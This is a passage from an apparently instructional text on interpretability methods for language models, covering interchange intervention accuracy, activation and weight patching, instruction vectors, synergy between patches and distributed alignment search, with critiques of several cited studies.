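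and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose a researcher takes *h*₁ to stand for the first input and *h*₂ for the second. Let the base be (false, true) and the source (true, true). Swapping the first input in the high-level model makes both inputs true, so it answers "true". In the network, *h*₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and *h*₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false".

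The swap fails because each hidden value mixes both inputs. If the researcher rotates the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) by 20 degrees to undo the mixing, the new coordinates equal the two inputs and every swap agrees with the high-level model. The error was in the alignment map, so a failed swap alone does not refute the high-level model.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports such a failure in a model that processes images as well as text. The hypothesis was that replacing one token's activation with one from another run would carry over that run's intermediate result. None of 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, though 13 changed the answer. This is strong evidence against the intermediate result being stored in those activations, but the network might still spread it over several positions. The evidence is also limited because the 384 swaps were repeated interventions on only 16 pairs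 of problems.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Checking every intervention is rarely practical. With 1,000 words and two operations there are 2,000 prompts, which make 4 million ordered pairs of base and source for each activation under study. Researchers therefore test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share on which the two models give the same answer:

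$$IIA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{\mathcal{L}}(b_k, s_k) = y_{\mathcal{H}}(b_k, s_k)\,\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *b* and *s* are the base and source prompts. The term $y_{\mathcal{L}}(b,s)$ is the network's answer to *b* after $\Pi_X$ is set to its value on *s*, and $y_{\mathcal{H}}(b,s)$ is the high-level model's answer after the same swap of *X*. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. When the base and source are the same prompt in every pair, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the fraction of prompts on which the network and the high-level model give the same answer.

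The table applies the formula to the two rival models. The network's answers are invented.

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Prediction if the operation is swapped | Prediction if the finished answer is swapped | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of "moonlight" (m) | Last letter of "garden" (n) | t | n | t |
| Last letter of "garden" (n) | First letter of "pencil" (p) | g | p | g |
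| First letter of "pencil" (p) | Last letter of "island" (d) | l | d | d |
| Last letter of "house" (e) | Last letter of "island" (d) | e | d | e |
| First letter of "moonlight" (m) | Last letter of "moonlight" (t) | t | t | t |
| Last letter of "pencil" (l) | First letter of "pencil" (p) | p | p | p |

The operation model matches the network on five of six pairs, an IIA of 83 percent, and the finished-answer model matches on three, or 50 percent. Both models match on the last two pairs because those pairs use the same word in both prompts. On the four pairs where the models disagree, the scores are 75 and 25 percent. If the network behaved the same way on a larger test in which 90 percent of pairs used the same word in both prompts, the scores would be 97.5 and 92.5 percent. The finished-answer model would then look nearly as good as the operation model, although it fails on three in four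 of the pairs where the models disagree.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the high-level model's answer after the swap, not its variables, rules or graph. By definition, abstraction requires agreement on every high-level variable, but two models with quite different graphs get the same IIA if they predict the same answers on the chosen pairs. Muratore and Mathis conclude that a researcher can locate a variable without writing a full algorithm, by listing the possible answers and stating which one should follow each swap. Because IIA uses only these answers, the choice of prompts determines which differences between causal models the score can reflect.

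### Choosing pairs on which the rivals disagree

Before running the network, the researcher should compute every rival explanation's prediction for every candidate pair of prompts, because some coincidences are easy to miss. For example, "moonlight" and "basket" both end in t, so if the source prompt asked for the last letter of "basket", the predicted output would again be the same whether the operation or the finished answer was transferred.

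Multiple-choice questions are a clean way to avoid this. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base question asks for the colour of coconuts and labels its four options X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, so the answer is C. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. Swapping in the source's position for the correct option should change the base answer to A, the base question's fourth label, while swapping in the source's finished answer should change it to D. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside networks, also changes both the position and the labels in some of its pairs.

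Another rival hypothesis is that the swap does nothing. If a researcher draws letter prompts at random, base and source have the same operation half the time, and the operation model then predicts no change. An activation with no influence on the answer would therefore score 50 percent. Mueller and colleagues faced this problem in addition, where the variable is the digit carried from the ones column to the tens. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping the carried 1 for a 0 should turn 42 into 32. A random source changes the predicted answer only about half the time, so for half of their pairs they chose a source that must change it.

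Pairs with no predicted change are also useful because they expose swaps that transfer more information than intended. In the fourth row of the table, both prompts ask for the last letter, so swapping only the operation should leave the answer as e. If the network answered d, the swapped activation would also have carried information about the source's word or letter.

It also helps to run each contrast in both directions. If a swap only damages the instruction and the network defaults to giving the first letter, swaps from "last" to "first" will look successful and swaps from "first" to "last" will not. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how language models carry out if-then rules in the prompt, runs both directions. It also counts a changed answer only if the two permitted answers together keep at least 30 percent of the probability. Without this condition, a swap that disrupts the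 output could count as a success because the other permitted answer happened to end up slightly more probable.

The prompts should also vary enough to expose a false causal model. Earlier studies had found good evidence that language models look up items by position in lists of two or three. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of twenty, position controlled one small Google model's answers near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of its answers in the middle.

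### Solved tasks, aligned tokens and several wordings

If the network cannot find the last letter of "garden", its activations on that prompt may not represent the variables in the hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues therefore discard every pair of prompts in which the network answers either one incorrectly. This would leave few pairs for a network like GPT-2 Small, which answered 6 percent of their multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 92 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

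A network can follow an instruction and still give a wrong answer. If the instruction asks for an animal's colour and the network names the wrong colour, it has followed the instruction but lacks the fact. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) also records whether an answer is of the kind the instruction asked for. If researchers discard the prompts that the network fails, the resulting IIA describes only the prompts it solves, so they should report what share they dropped. Muratore and Mathis avoid this problem by taking the expected answers from the network itself, including the wrong ones.

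A swap copies an activation from a position in the source prompt to a position in the base prompt, so the tokens at those positions must correspond. If the source word takes three tokens and the base word takes one, the same position number may fall on the word in one prompt and on punctuation in the other. Pola and Balasubramanian require the original and changed instructions to match token for token. Mueller and colleagues choose positions by role, such as the label of the correct option, wherever it falls in the prompt. Either method works, but the researcher must choose one before looking at the results.

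Wording causes a subtler problem. *O* is an operation, but the prompt expresses it with the word "last", so a swapped activation may carry the word's identity as well as its meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that one value of a variable can be phrased in many ways, each with its own effect, so the variable has no single effect until the researcher accounts for the phrasings. One remedy is to vary the phrasing and show that the effect stays the same. In the letter task, activations from source prompts that say "final letter" or "the letter at the end" should also change m to t.

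### Instruction first or word first

In Pola and Balasubramanian's prompts, the word comes before the instruction. The token "last" can therefore attend to "moonlight", and at a middle layer its activation may hold either the operation or already the letter t. Their base and source prompts use the same word, so swapping the activation should produce t in either case. The pairs are adequate for finding the layer at which swapping the instruction stops changing the answer, but they do not show what the swapped activation contains.

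Bigoulaeva and colleagues also use pairs of prompts that share an input, such as one adjective with an instruction to give either its comparative or its antonym, but they put the instruction first. The activation at the last token of the instruction cannot depend on the adjective, which comes later, so it cannot contain the finished answer. The pair of "moonlight" prompts in the letter task becomes informative at that token if the instruction comes first. If swapping the activation there changes the answer from m to t, the network must have applied the swapped instruction to the word afterwards.

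A chat prompt with a system instruction normally puts the instruction before the input. The last position of the prompt can attend to both, so the researcher still needs source prompts with a different word to test that position. Comparing the two orders is worthwhile, but reversing the order changes the computation the network has to perform. The network can prepare the operation before it reads the word if the instruction comes first, but if the word comes first, it must either keep the whole word available or store both letters in advance. A causal model that passes in one order therefore needs a separate test in the other.

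## Finding where an instruction takes effect

A researcher who tests a causal model by swapping activations has to know which activations to swap. A 100-token prompt in a network with 32 layers has 3,200 combinations of layer and position, and each layer contains many heads and neurons. Researchers narrow the search by patching one place at a time and recording how much the answer changes. Patching alone does not show what the network computes at these places, and the patching results don't fully support several published conclusions about instructions.

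### How patching locates an effect

Suppose the base prompt asks for the first letter of "moonlight", the source prompt asks for the last letter, and the instruction comes before the word. The researcher patches the residual stream from the source run into the base run, at one layer and position at a time, and records each answer. The answers form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each position.

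The results at the edges of this grid are known in advance. Before the first layer, replacing the activation of "first" with that of "last" is the same as editing the prompt, so the network gives the source's answer. After the last layer, the network computes the next token from the final position alone, so replacing that position's activation always gives the source's answer and replacing any other has no effect. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the information moves from the instruction towards the final position.

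Patching the residual stream at one position replaces everything that earlier layers have written there, so it shows whether the information has reached that position by that layer. Patching the output of one attention head replaces only that head's contribution, so it can show which head moved the information.

Researchers can also choose between inserting information and removing it. To insert it, they start from a run that lacks the instruction and copy in an activation from a run that has it. If the right answer appears, the activation was sufficient, given everything else in the base run. To remove it, they start from a normal run and overwrite an activation with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. If the model no longer answers correctly, the activation was necessary. Swapping an activation for "first" with one for "last" removes one instruction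 and inserts the other. Any of these replacements can produce activations that never occur in normal runs, so researchers need to check for this separately.

The last choice is what to measure. The share of changed answers is easy to understand but misses small effects. Many researchers use the logit, the network's raw score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. A logit can mislead on its own, because a patch that raises every token's logit by 2 leaves the correct token's probability unchanged. Bigoulaeva and colleagues give this as their reason for relying mainly on reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct token has the highest score, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth.

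### The "onset" of instruction following

Pola and Balasubramanian used patching to find the layer at which a network starts to carry out an instruction. They tested three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the letter task, they used a lookup task and a quotation task. In the lookup task, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and then names the field whose value the network should return. In the quotation task, Jack suggests going to the park and Ben suggests the river, and the network must name who wanted to go to one of these places. The base and source prompts differ only in a keyword, such as "glyph" or "fruit".

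They replaced the residual stream at the keyword, one layer at a time, and measured the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the network switched to the source's answer. In every task and model, the flip rate was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero in later ones. To locate the fall, they fitted a step function to the flip rates across layers, with one average before the break and another after it. They call the layer at the break the onset and interpret it as the point where the network moves from reading the instruction to executing it.

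Pola and Balasubramanian also combined the tasks in pairs. For example, a record lists "color: indigo" and "animal: camel", and the network has to select a field and return the first letter of its value. The onset came at about the same layer as in the single tasks. They conclude that the network has formed its plan by this layer, and that later layers execute it without reading the keyword again.

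### What the drop establishes

Some of this pattern follows from the design. If the network answers both prompts correctly, swapping the keyword before the first layer must change the answer and swapping it after the last layer cannot, so the flip rate has to fall somewhere in between. The empirical findings are where it falls and how sharply.

Fitting a step returns a break for any curve, so the break alone does not show how sharp the change is. In a 16-layer network, the break falls after the eighth layer whether the flip rate drops from 1 to 0 at that point or declines from 1 to 0 in equal steps from the first layer to the last. The average flip rates before and after the break distinguish the two cases. They are 1 and 0 for the sudden drop, and about 0.77 and 0.23 for the steady decline.

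A more serious problem is that the list comes before the keyword, so the activation at the keyword may already hold the answer, as in the letter task. The onset would then mark where a finished answer leaves the keyword's position, and the network would have executed the instruction before that point.

A source prompt that asks for the fruit in a different list, such as "glyph: delta" and "fruit: mango", would show whether the network looks up the value at the keyword. In the earliest layers, the swap should produce "orange" from the base list, because the activation there represents little more than the word "fruit". If "mango" becomes common in later layers before the flip rate drops, the lookup has happened at the keyword.

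The study's control cannot rule this out either. To check that patching alone did not flip answers, Pola and Balasubramanian also swapped activations at positions in the list, and no answers flipped at any layer. But the list is identical in both prompts and comes before the only word that differs, so its activations are the same in both runs and swapping them changes nothing. This control could reveal a software bug but not an artefact of patching. A better control would replace the keyword's activation with one from a different prompt that requests the same field, which should leave the answer unchanged.

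The drop shows that, by the onset, enough of the information distinguishing the two prompts has reached later positions to determine the answer. That information might be the requested field, the retrieved value or both. Later layers may still read the keyword, but its effect may be outweighed by information stored elsewhere. A researcher could test this by patching the later positions with and without the keyword and checking whether including it flips more answers.

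At any layer, replacing the keyword and all later positions together must produce the source's answer, because everything earlier is the same in both runs. Information that has left the keyword is therefore in the later positions, which include the words "Final answer only: one word" and the final position. Pola and Balasubramanian patched only the final position. In the 8B model, this had almost no effect before the onset and more afterwards, but its flip rate never reached that of the keyword. They interpret this as a weaker, compressed form of the instruction. However, the flip rate at the final position has to reach the keyword's by the end of the last layer, because the final position alone determines the answer there. We suspect that the sweep stopped before that point or that the patched token was not the one from which the network produced its answer.

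The combined tasks also support less than the study claims. We would expect the onset to stay the same if the selected field moves out of the keyword at the same depth in both kinds of task, so an unchanged onset doesn't show when the network performs the second step.

### Instruction vectors

Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid the problem of a retrieved answer by putting the instruction first. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences. Their eight tasks include giving an adjective's antonym, naming an animal's typical colour, saying whether an animal can fly, and deciding whether a reply implies yes or no.

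In one experiment, researchers ran the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token of the instruction. They then ran the query with a single filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's activation at one, two or three layers with the saved activation. If the correct answer became more probable, the saved activation contained usable information about the task. They call the saved activations instruction vectors.

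Their main claim is that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers together achieves at least as much as the sum of their separate effects:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

where *f* is the improvement in the chosen measure. Their detailed results for the 1B models are more mixed, as these averages show.

| Model and task | Measure | One layer alone | Other layer alone | Both layers |
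|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, whether an animal can fly | Reciprocal rank | At most 0.05 (layer 4) | At most 0.05 (layer 8) | 0.17 |
| Base, animal colour | Reciprocal rank | 0.11 (layer 6) | 0.10 (layer 7) | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned, antonym | Reciprocal rank | 0.14 (layer 3) | At most 0.08 (layer 14) | 0.14 |
| Base, implied yes or no | Logit | 0.93 (layer 0) | 0.98 (layer 1) | 1.02 |

Some entries read "at most" because Bigoulaeva and colleagues list only the ten best combinations for each task, and these layers do not appear there on their own. The two layers together achieve clearly more than the sum of their separate effects in the first row, which is synergy, and less than the sum in the second and fourth rows. For the antonym task, adding layer 14 to layer 3 made no visible difference.

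The significance tests are inconclusive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored each sample 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, then applied a t-test. All the test statistics are about −1,000 or lower, and −985 recurs. If the inequality held in half of 100 samples, comparing that share with 50 instead of 0.5 would give −985, so someone appears to have entered a percentage where the test needed a proportion. If so, the tiny p-values are meaningless. Working backwards from the statistics for the fine-tuned 1B model, we calculate that the inequality held in 84 of 100 samples for layers 3 and 13 on the colour task, but in only 39 for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, which is one of the study's main examples.

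The inequality can also hold when there is no synergy. Layer 15 is the last layer of the 1B models, so changing the filler's activation there cannot affect the answer. Layers 3 and 15 together therefore score the same as layer 3 alone, and this tie counts as superadditive. The inequality is also too easy to satisfy when patches do harm. In the base model, patching layer 3 lowered the antonym's logit by 5.42, patching layer 5 lowered it by 6.17, and patching both lowered it by 6.29. This satisfies the inequality because −6.29 is greater than −11.59, the sum of the separate effects.

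Where synergy does occur, the explanation is fairly ordinary, because the two patches alter the same position at successive stages. In the full prompt, the activation at the last instruction token takes in more information from the earlier instruction tokens as it passes through the layers. Those earlier tokens are missing from the patched run, so after a patch at layer 4 the activation may drift from its full-prompt value, which a second patch at layer 8 restores.

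### Synergy does not rule out causal graphs

In a causal model based on a directed acyclic graph (one whose arrows never form a loop), the arrows into a variable show only its direct causes. The variable's rule can combine those causes in any way, as the example of one-sentence answers showed, so the model can represent two variables that jointly determine a third. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that the graph cannot represent this because an arrow connects only two variables, and they conclude that synergy invalidates such models.

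Suppose a network gives the right answer only if part *A* and part *B* both carry the instruction. The graph is *A* → answer ← *B*, and the rule is "*A* and *B*". In a second network, either part is enough, and in a third, each part contributes half of the effect. The table shows the change in a score that runs from 0 (no instruction) to 1 (full instruction) for each network.

| Rule for the answer | Insert *A* | Insert *B* | Insert both | Remove *A* | Remove *B* | Remove both |
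|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Either part enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

All three networks have the same graph and differ only in the rule. Scoring parts one at a time and adding up the scores fails in the first two. In the AND network, a researcher who inserts one part at a time would discard both. Removing one part at a time would lead the researcher to both, but the scores would add up to −2, while the true total effect is −1. In the OR network, the researcher would find both parts by inserting them one at a time, but neither by removing them one at a time.

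Automatic searches for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, often rely on such single-part scores. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rightly warn that these scores can undervalue a part whose effect depends on another. Testing parts in combination addresses this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 32-layer network has 496 pairs of layers at a single position, and a network with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs of heads.

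### Synergy and the output scale

Synergy between patches can depend on the scale used to measure it, as can the interaction between a system instruction and a user's request. Suppose that each of two patches improves the correct token's rank by a factor of ten. If the token starts at rank 100, either patch alone moves it to rank 10, and both together move it to rank 1. The reciprocal rank goes from 0.01 to 0.1 with one patch and to 1 with both, so each patch alone gains 0.09 and the pair gains 0.99. The patches appear strongly synergistic in reciprocal rank, even though their effects add exactly on a logarithmic scale of rank.

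Probabilities behave similarly. Suppose each patch adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. If the probability of being right starts at 0.25 percent, one patch raises it to 4.7 percent and both raise it to 50 percent, so the patches look superadditive. If it starts at 50 percent, one patch raises it to 95.3 percent and both raise it to 99.8 percent, so the same patches look redundant.

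If each patch alone improves the score and the pair improves it further, some increasing rescaling of the score will make the two effects add. No rescaling can remove the interaction when neither patch has any effect alone but the pair does, as in the AND network. To show that a synergy does not depend on the scale, a researcher therefore needs single effects very close to zero, not just small compared with the joint effect.

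In the flying task, the effect of patching depended on the measure. In the base 1B model, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17, but patching any combination of one or two layers lowered the correct answer's logit by at least 0.40. The patches probably lowered the logits of competing tokens even more, which moved the correct token up the ranking.

### Parts that hide each other's effect

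The OR network is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods systematically miss such causes, because removing any one of them leaves the outcome unchanged. For example, a system instruction might say "answer in French" at the beginning and again at the end. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither has any influence.

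Networks can also compensate for damage. McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another sometimes made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in language models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have made it robust to missing parts. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most probable token. If an earlier layer contributes less to that token's score, these layers may reduce the score less, which also hides part of the damage.

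The self-repair of a head can be measured by comparing the change in its direct effect with the change in the final logit. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to a token's logit without passing through later layers. Suppose a researcher replaces the head's output with one from another text, and the direct effect falls by 2 but the final logit falls by only 0.5. Later parts of the model have then made up for the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this kind of comparison to the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a small research model, on one million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was imperfect, so removing a head usually left a small but noticeable change in the logit.

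Self-repair and simple redundancy have different causal graphs. In the OR network, *A* and *B* are both active all along. With self-repair, the backup changes its behaviour because *A* has changed, so the graph needs an arrow from *A* to the backup. To distinguish them, a researcher can remove *A* while holding the backup at its value from the normal run. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the backup had been responding to the loss of *A*. If the answer is still right, *B*'s normal activity was already enough to produce it.

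Changing the first cause in a chain can also leave the final outcome the same. Mueller retells a standard philosophical example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, changing one attention head may change a second head that affects the answer, yet leave the answer the same.

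Methods that keep only the parts with a measurable effect on the answer will miss some earlier steps. Mueller shows this with a feature (a direction in activation space) that helps Pythia-70M continue numbered lists. A published circuit for the task showed nothing leading to this feature. Mueller then measured effects on the feature's activation instead of the answer, and found a chain of earlier features that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This suggests measuring an instruction's effect on an intermediate variable as well as on the final answer.

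### Early digests and just-in-time representations

A network could process an instruction right after reading it or only when producing an answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that the processing happens early. Inserting the activation from the instruction's last token into a prompt without an instruction helps the network answer. This token comes before the query, so its activation must contain some usable information about the task before the network reads the query.

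It is less clear how much of the instruction's influence passes through that position. The best pairs of layers in the 1B models raised the average reciprocal rank, which is 1 when every answer is correct, by 0.04 to 0.17 on the adjective and animal tasks. The rest of the influence may come from other instruction tokens, which the network can still attend to while it processes the query. A direct test would use the full prompt and block all later positions from attending to any instruction token except the last. If accuracy stayed high, the information already gathered at that last token would be enough for the network to follow the instruction.

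Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise the task from the instruction's last token, using 200 rephrasings of each instruction. The probe was more than 98 percent accurate, even in base models, so the tasks are easy to tell apart in the activations. The vocabulary alone may be enough to do this, because most rephrasings of the flying task will mention flying. The probe's accuracy does not show which layers matter for behaviour. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, patching worked best within about two layers of where a probe was most accurate in two base models, but ten layers later in two instruction-tuned models.

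To learn how the network uses the digest, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from each token to the answer in the 1B models. They replaced every nonlinear step with a linear one that matches it at the current input, and followed only the tokens that each head attended to most. They counted a path if its contribution alone would rank the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. The last instruction token usually had the most paths, but not in the flying task. That task's instruction has a second sentence asking for "yes" or "no", and the full stop after the first sentence had more paths than the one at the end.

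Different instructions used similar heads in the early layers and different heads in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors act as circuit selectors, meaning they determine which later parts of the network process the query. This is plausible, but their method involves no intervention, so the later heads might differ only because an antonym and a comparative are different outputs. A stronger test would insert the antonym instruction's vector into a prompt that asks for a comparative and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern along with the answer.

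*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. It studied how networks infer a task from the evidence in their context, and looked for representations that make a network perform the same task when moved to another prompt. Networks remained sensitive to the task throughout the context, but they formed these transferable representations only when needed, rather than gradually refining a single one.

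We think the two findings are compatible. A network could store a weak summary at the end of the instruction and build a stronger representation near the answer. The studies also used different prompts and positions, and the second relied mainly on patching a single token at a single layer. This method can miss representations spread over several tokens or layers, a limitation stated in the paper. A representation that appears late may therefore have existed earlier in a form that a single patch could not transfer.

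*Represented but misread* (2026) gives some evidence for such a mixture. It swapped activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt. At layers 6 to 10, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations at the instruction alone transferred 34 to 48 percent of the difference in behaviour. Inserting them at the positions after the text that the instruction referred to transferred about as much.

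### Instructions and worked examples

A developer can specify a task with an instruction, such as "map a country to its capital", or with worked examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago". If both led to the same internal variable, a causal model could use a single "operation" variable for both. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 simple tasks.

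They used function vectors, which are built from attention heads in three steps:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that specify the task.
2. Insert each average into an uninformative prompt and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. For examples, the uninformative prompts had shuffled answers. For instructions, they contained unrelated text or an instruction for another task.
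3. Select the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks and add their averages for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent on prompts without an instruction. The vectors therefore carry enough information to make the network perform the task.

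The models mostly used different heads for instructions and examples. Of the top 20 heads for each, only 7 were the same in the Llama 3.2 3B models and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. This is still more overlap than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. Accuracy generally fell less when they selected heads with instructions and averaged over prompts with examples than when they did the reverse.

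Adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain comes from the size of the change rather than its content.

The top heads for instructions had smaller individual effects than those for examples. Davidson and colleagues infer that the network spreads instruction processing over more heads. This is reasonable, but they scored the heads one at a time, and heads that only work together would also get low scores, as in the AND network. Distinguishing these explanations would require patching groups of heads. A researcher who has located an operation variable using worked examples can't yet assume that system instructions use the same heads.

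### Patching weights instead of activations

All of these experiments are designed to find where an instruction acts while the network runs. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead look for where training stored the ability to follow the instruction. They give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, and copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model.

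They measured success by how far the copied weights moved the base model's activation towards an average direction in activation space that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. They tested six formatting instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas, mostly in Llama 3.2 3B. They chose these six because the directions for other instructions were too weak for the method.

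For the capital-letters instruction, patching activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads severely damaged performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on.

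The early neurons also seemed to work together. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small group made it collapse suddenly, so scores for single neurons would understate their importance here too. The two methods also measure different things. Weight patching would attribute none of the behaviour to a neuron whose weights were the same before and after instruction tuning, even if the network could not follow the instruction without it.

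## Finding the model's variables inside the network

In the letter task, the activation at the last position may hold the operation, the word and the finished letter together. To test whether the activation encodes the operation as a separate variable, the researcher has to find the part that represents it and swap only that part.

### Variables spread across neurons

There is little reason to expect each variable to have its own neuron, meaning one of the numbers in the activation, or its own group of neurons. Later layers read weighted sums of these numbers, so they can read a variable spread over 300 neurons as easily as a variable in one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes another reason, called superposition. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron has to help represent several.

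In the small network with two hidden values, the variables were also already present, but as directions in activation space rather than as single neurons. A researcher can work out the right rotation by hand for an activation of two numbers, but it has to be learned for an activation of 4,096.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from the high-level model's predictions:

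1. Choose a layer, a position and the number of coordinates *k* that the variable may occupy. Start with a random rotation *R*.
2. Run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Rotate both activations.
4. Replace *k* coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the later layers compute the answer.
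6. Swap the variable in the high-level model and note its answer.
7. Adjust *R* by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give that answer, and repeat with new pairs.

Steps 3 to 5 insert the activation

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R h_b + m\circ R h_s\big)$$

where *m* is a list with 1 for each swapped coordinate and 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. Step 7 reduces the loss

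$$\text{Loss}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y_{\mathcal{H}}(b,s)\mid b, h'\big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the network, continuing the base run from *h′*, gives the high-level model's answer. The network's own weights never change. Afterwards, the researcher measures the IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the two-number example, the base (false, true) has hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the source (true, true) has (0.60, 1.28). The right rotation turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the high-level model predicts.

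The swap depends only on the subspace that the *k* coordinates define. Rotating the coordinates within that subspace doesn't change the swap, so a single learned direction in it has no meaning of its own.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS on networks trained for the earlier task with two pairs of shapes, to test whether the networks check each pair before comparing the results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 100 percent, while a search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60 percent. Chance is about 50 percent. These scores were measured on the same input pairs used to learn the rotation. In the third layer, DAS scored little better than chance, probably because the network had already combined the two checks.

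They also applied a second rotation inside the learned subspace for the first pair, to look for a part that carried the first object's identity. This rotation scored about 50 percent, so the subspace seems to hold only whether the objects are equal.

The same test gave the opposite result for BERT, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". DAS found a subspace that appeared to carry the relation between the two words, again with an IIA of 100 percent. But the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, because later layers can compute the relation from the words. Likewise, a subspace that seems to carry "the input meets the instruction's condition" may instead hold the condition and the input separately.

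### A price range in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose *k* in advance, and trying every value for a large activation would take thousands of runs. Boundless DAS learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation. It replaces the 0s and 1s in *m* with weights between them:

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *i* is the coordinate's index, *σ* is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the learned boundaries. Coordinates between the boundaries get a weight near 1 and the others a weight near 0. Training starts with a large *β* so that gradient descent can move the boundaries, then reduces *β* until the weights are almost exactly 0 or 1.

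Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used this method to study how Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model based on Meta's LLaMA, applies an instruction to an input. The instruction was to say yes only if something costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. The input was a third amount, such as 3.50 dollars. They drew the amounts at random but kept the two limits 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors when the range was narrower or wider. Alpaca answered 85 percent of the prompts correctly.

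Wu and colleagues compared four causal models that all solve the task perfectly. In an invented example, the base prompt has the range 1.30 to 8.55 and the amount 0.50, and the source prompt has the range 4.00 to 9.00 and the amount 9.50. The correct answer to both is no. The table gives each model's prediction for this pair and the highest IIA that Wu and colleagues found for it at any layer and position.

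| Causal model | Intermediate variable | Predicted answer after the swap | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | Yes | 0.90 |
| Both boundaries | The same, and whether the amount is below the upper bound | Yes if the lower-bound variable is swapped, no if the other is | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | No | 0.70 |
| Range | The two bounds together | No | 0.72 |

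The source's amount is above its lower bound, and the base's amount is below its upper bound. Combining these two results gives "yes", although each prompt alone gives "no". A network that only copied the source's final answer would output "no", so such pairs are strong tests of the boundary models.

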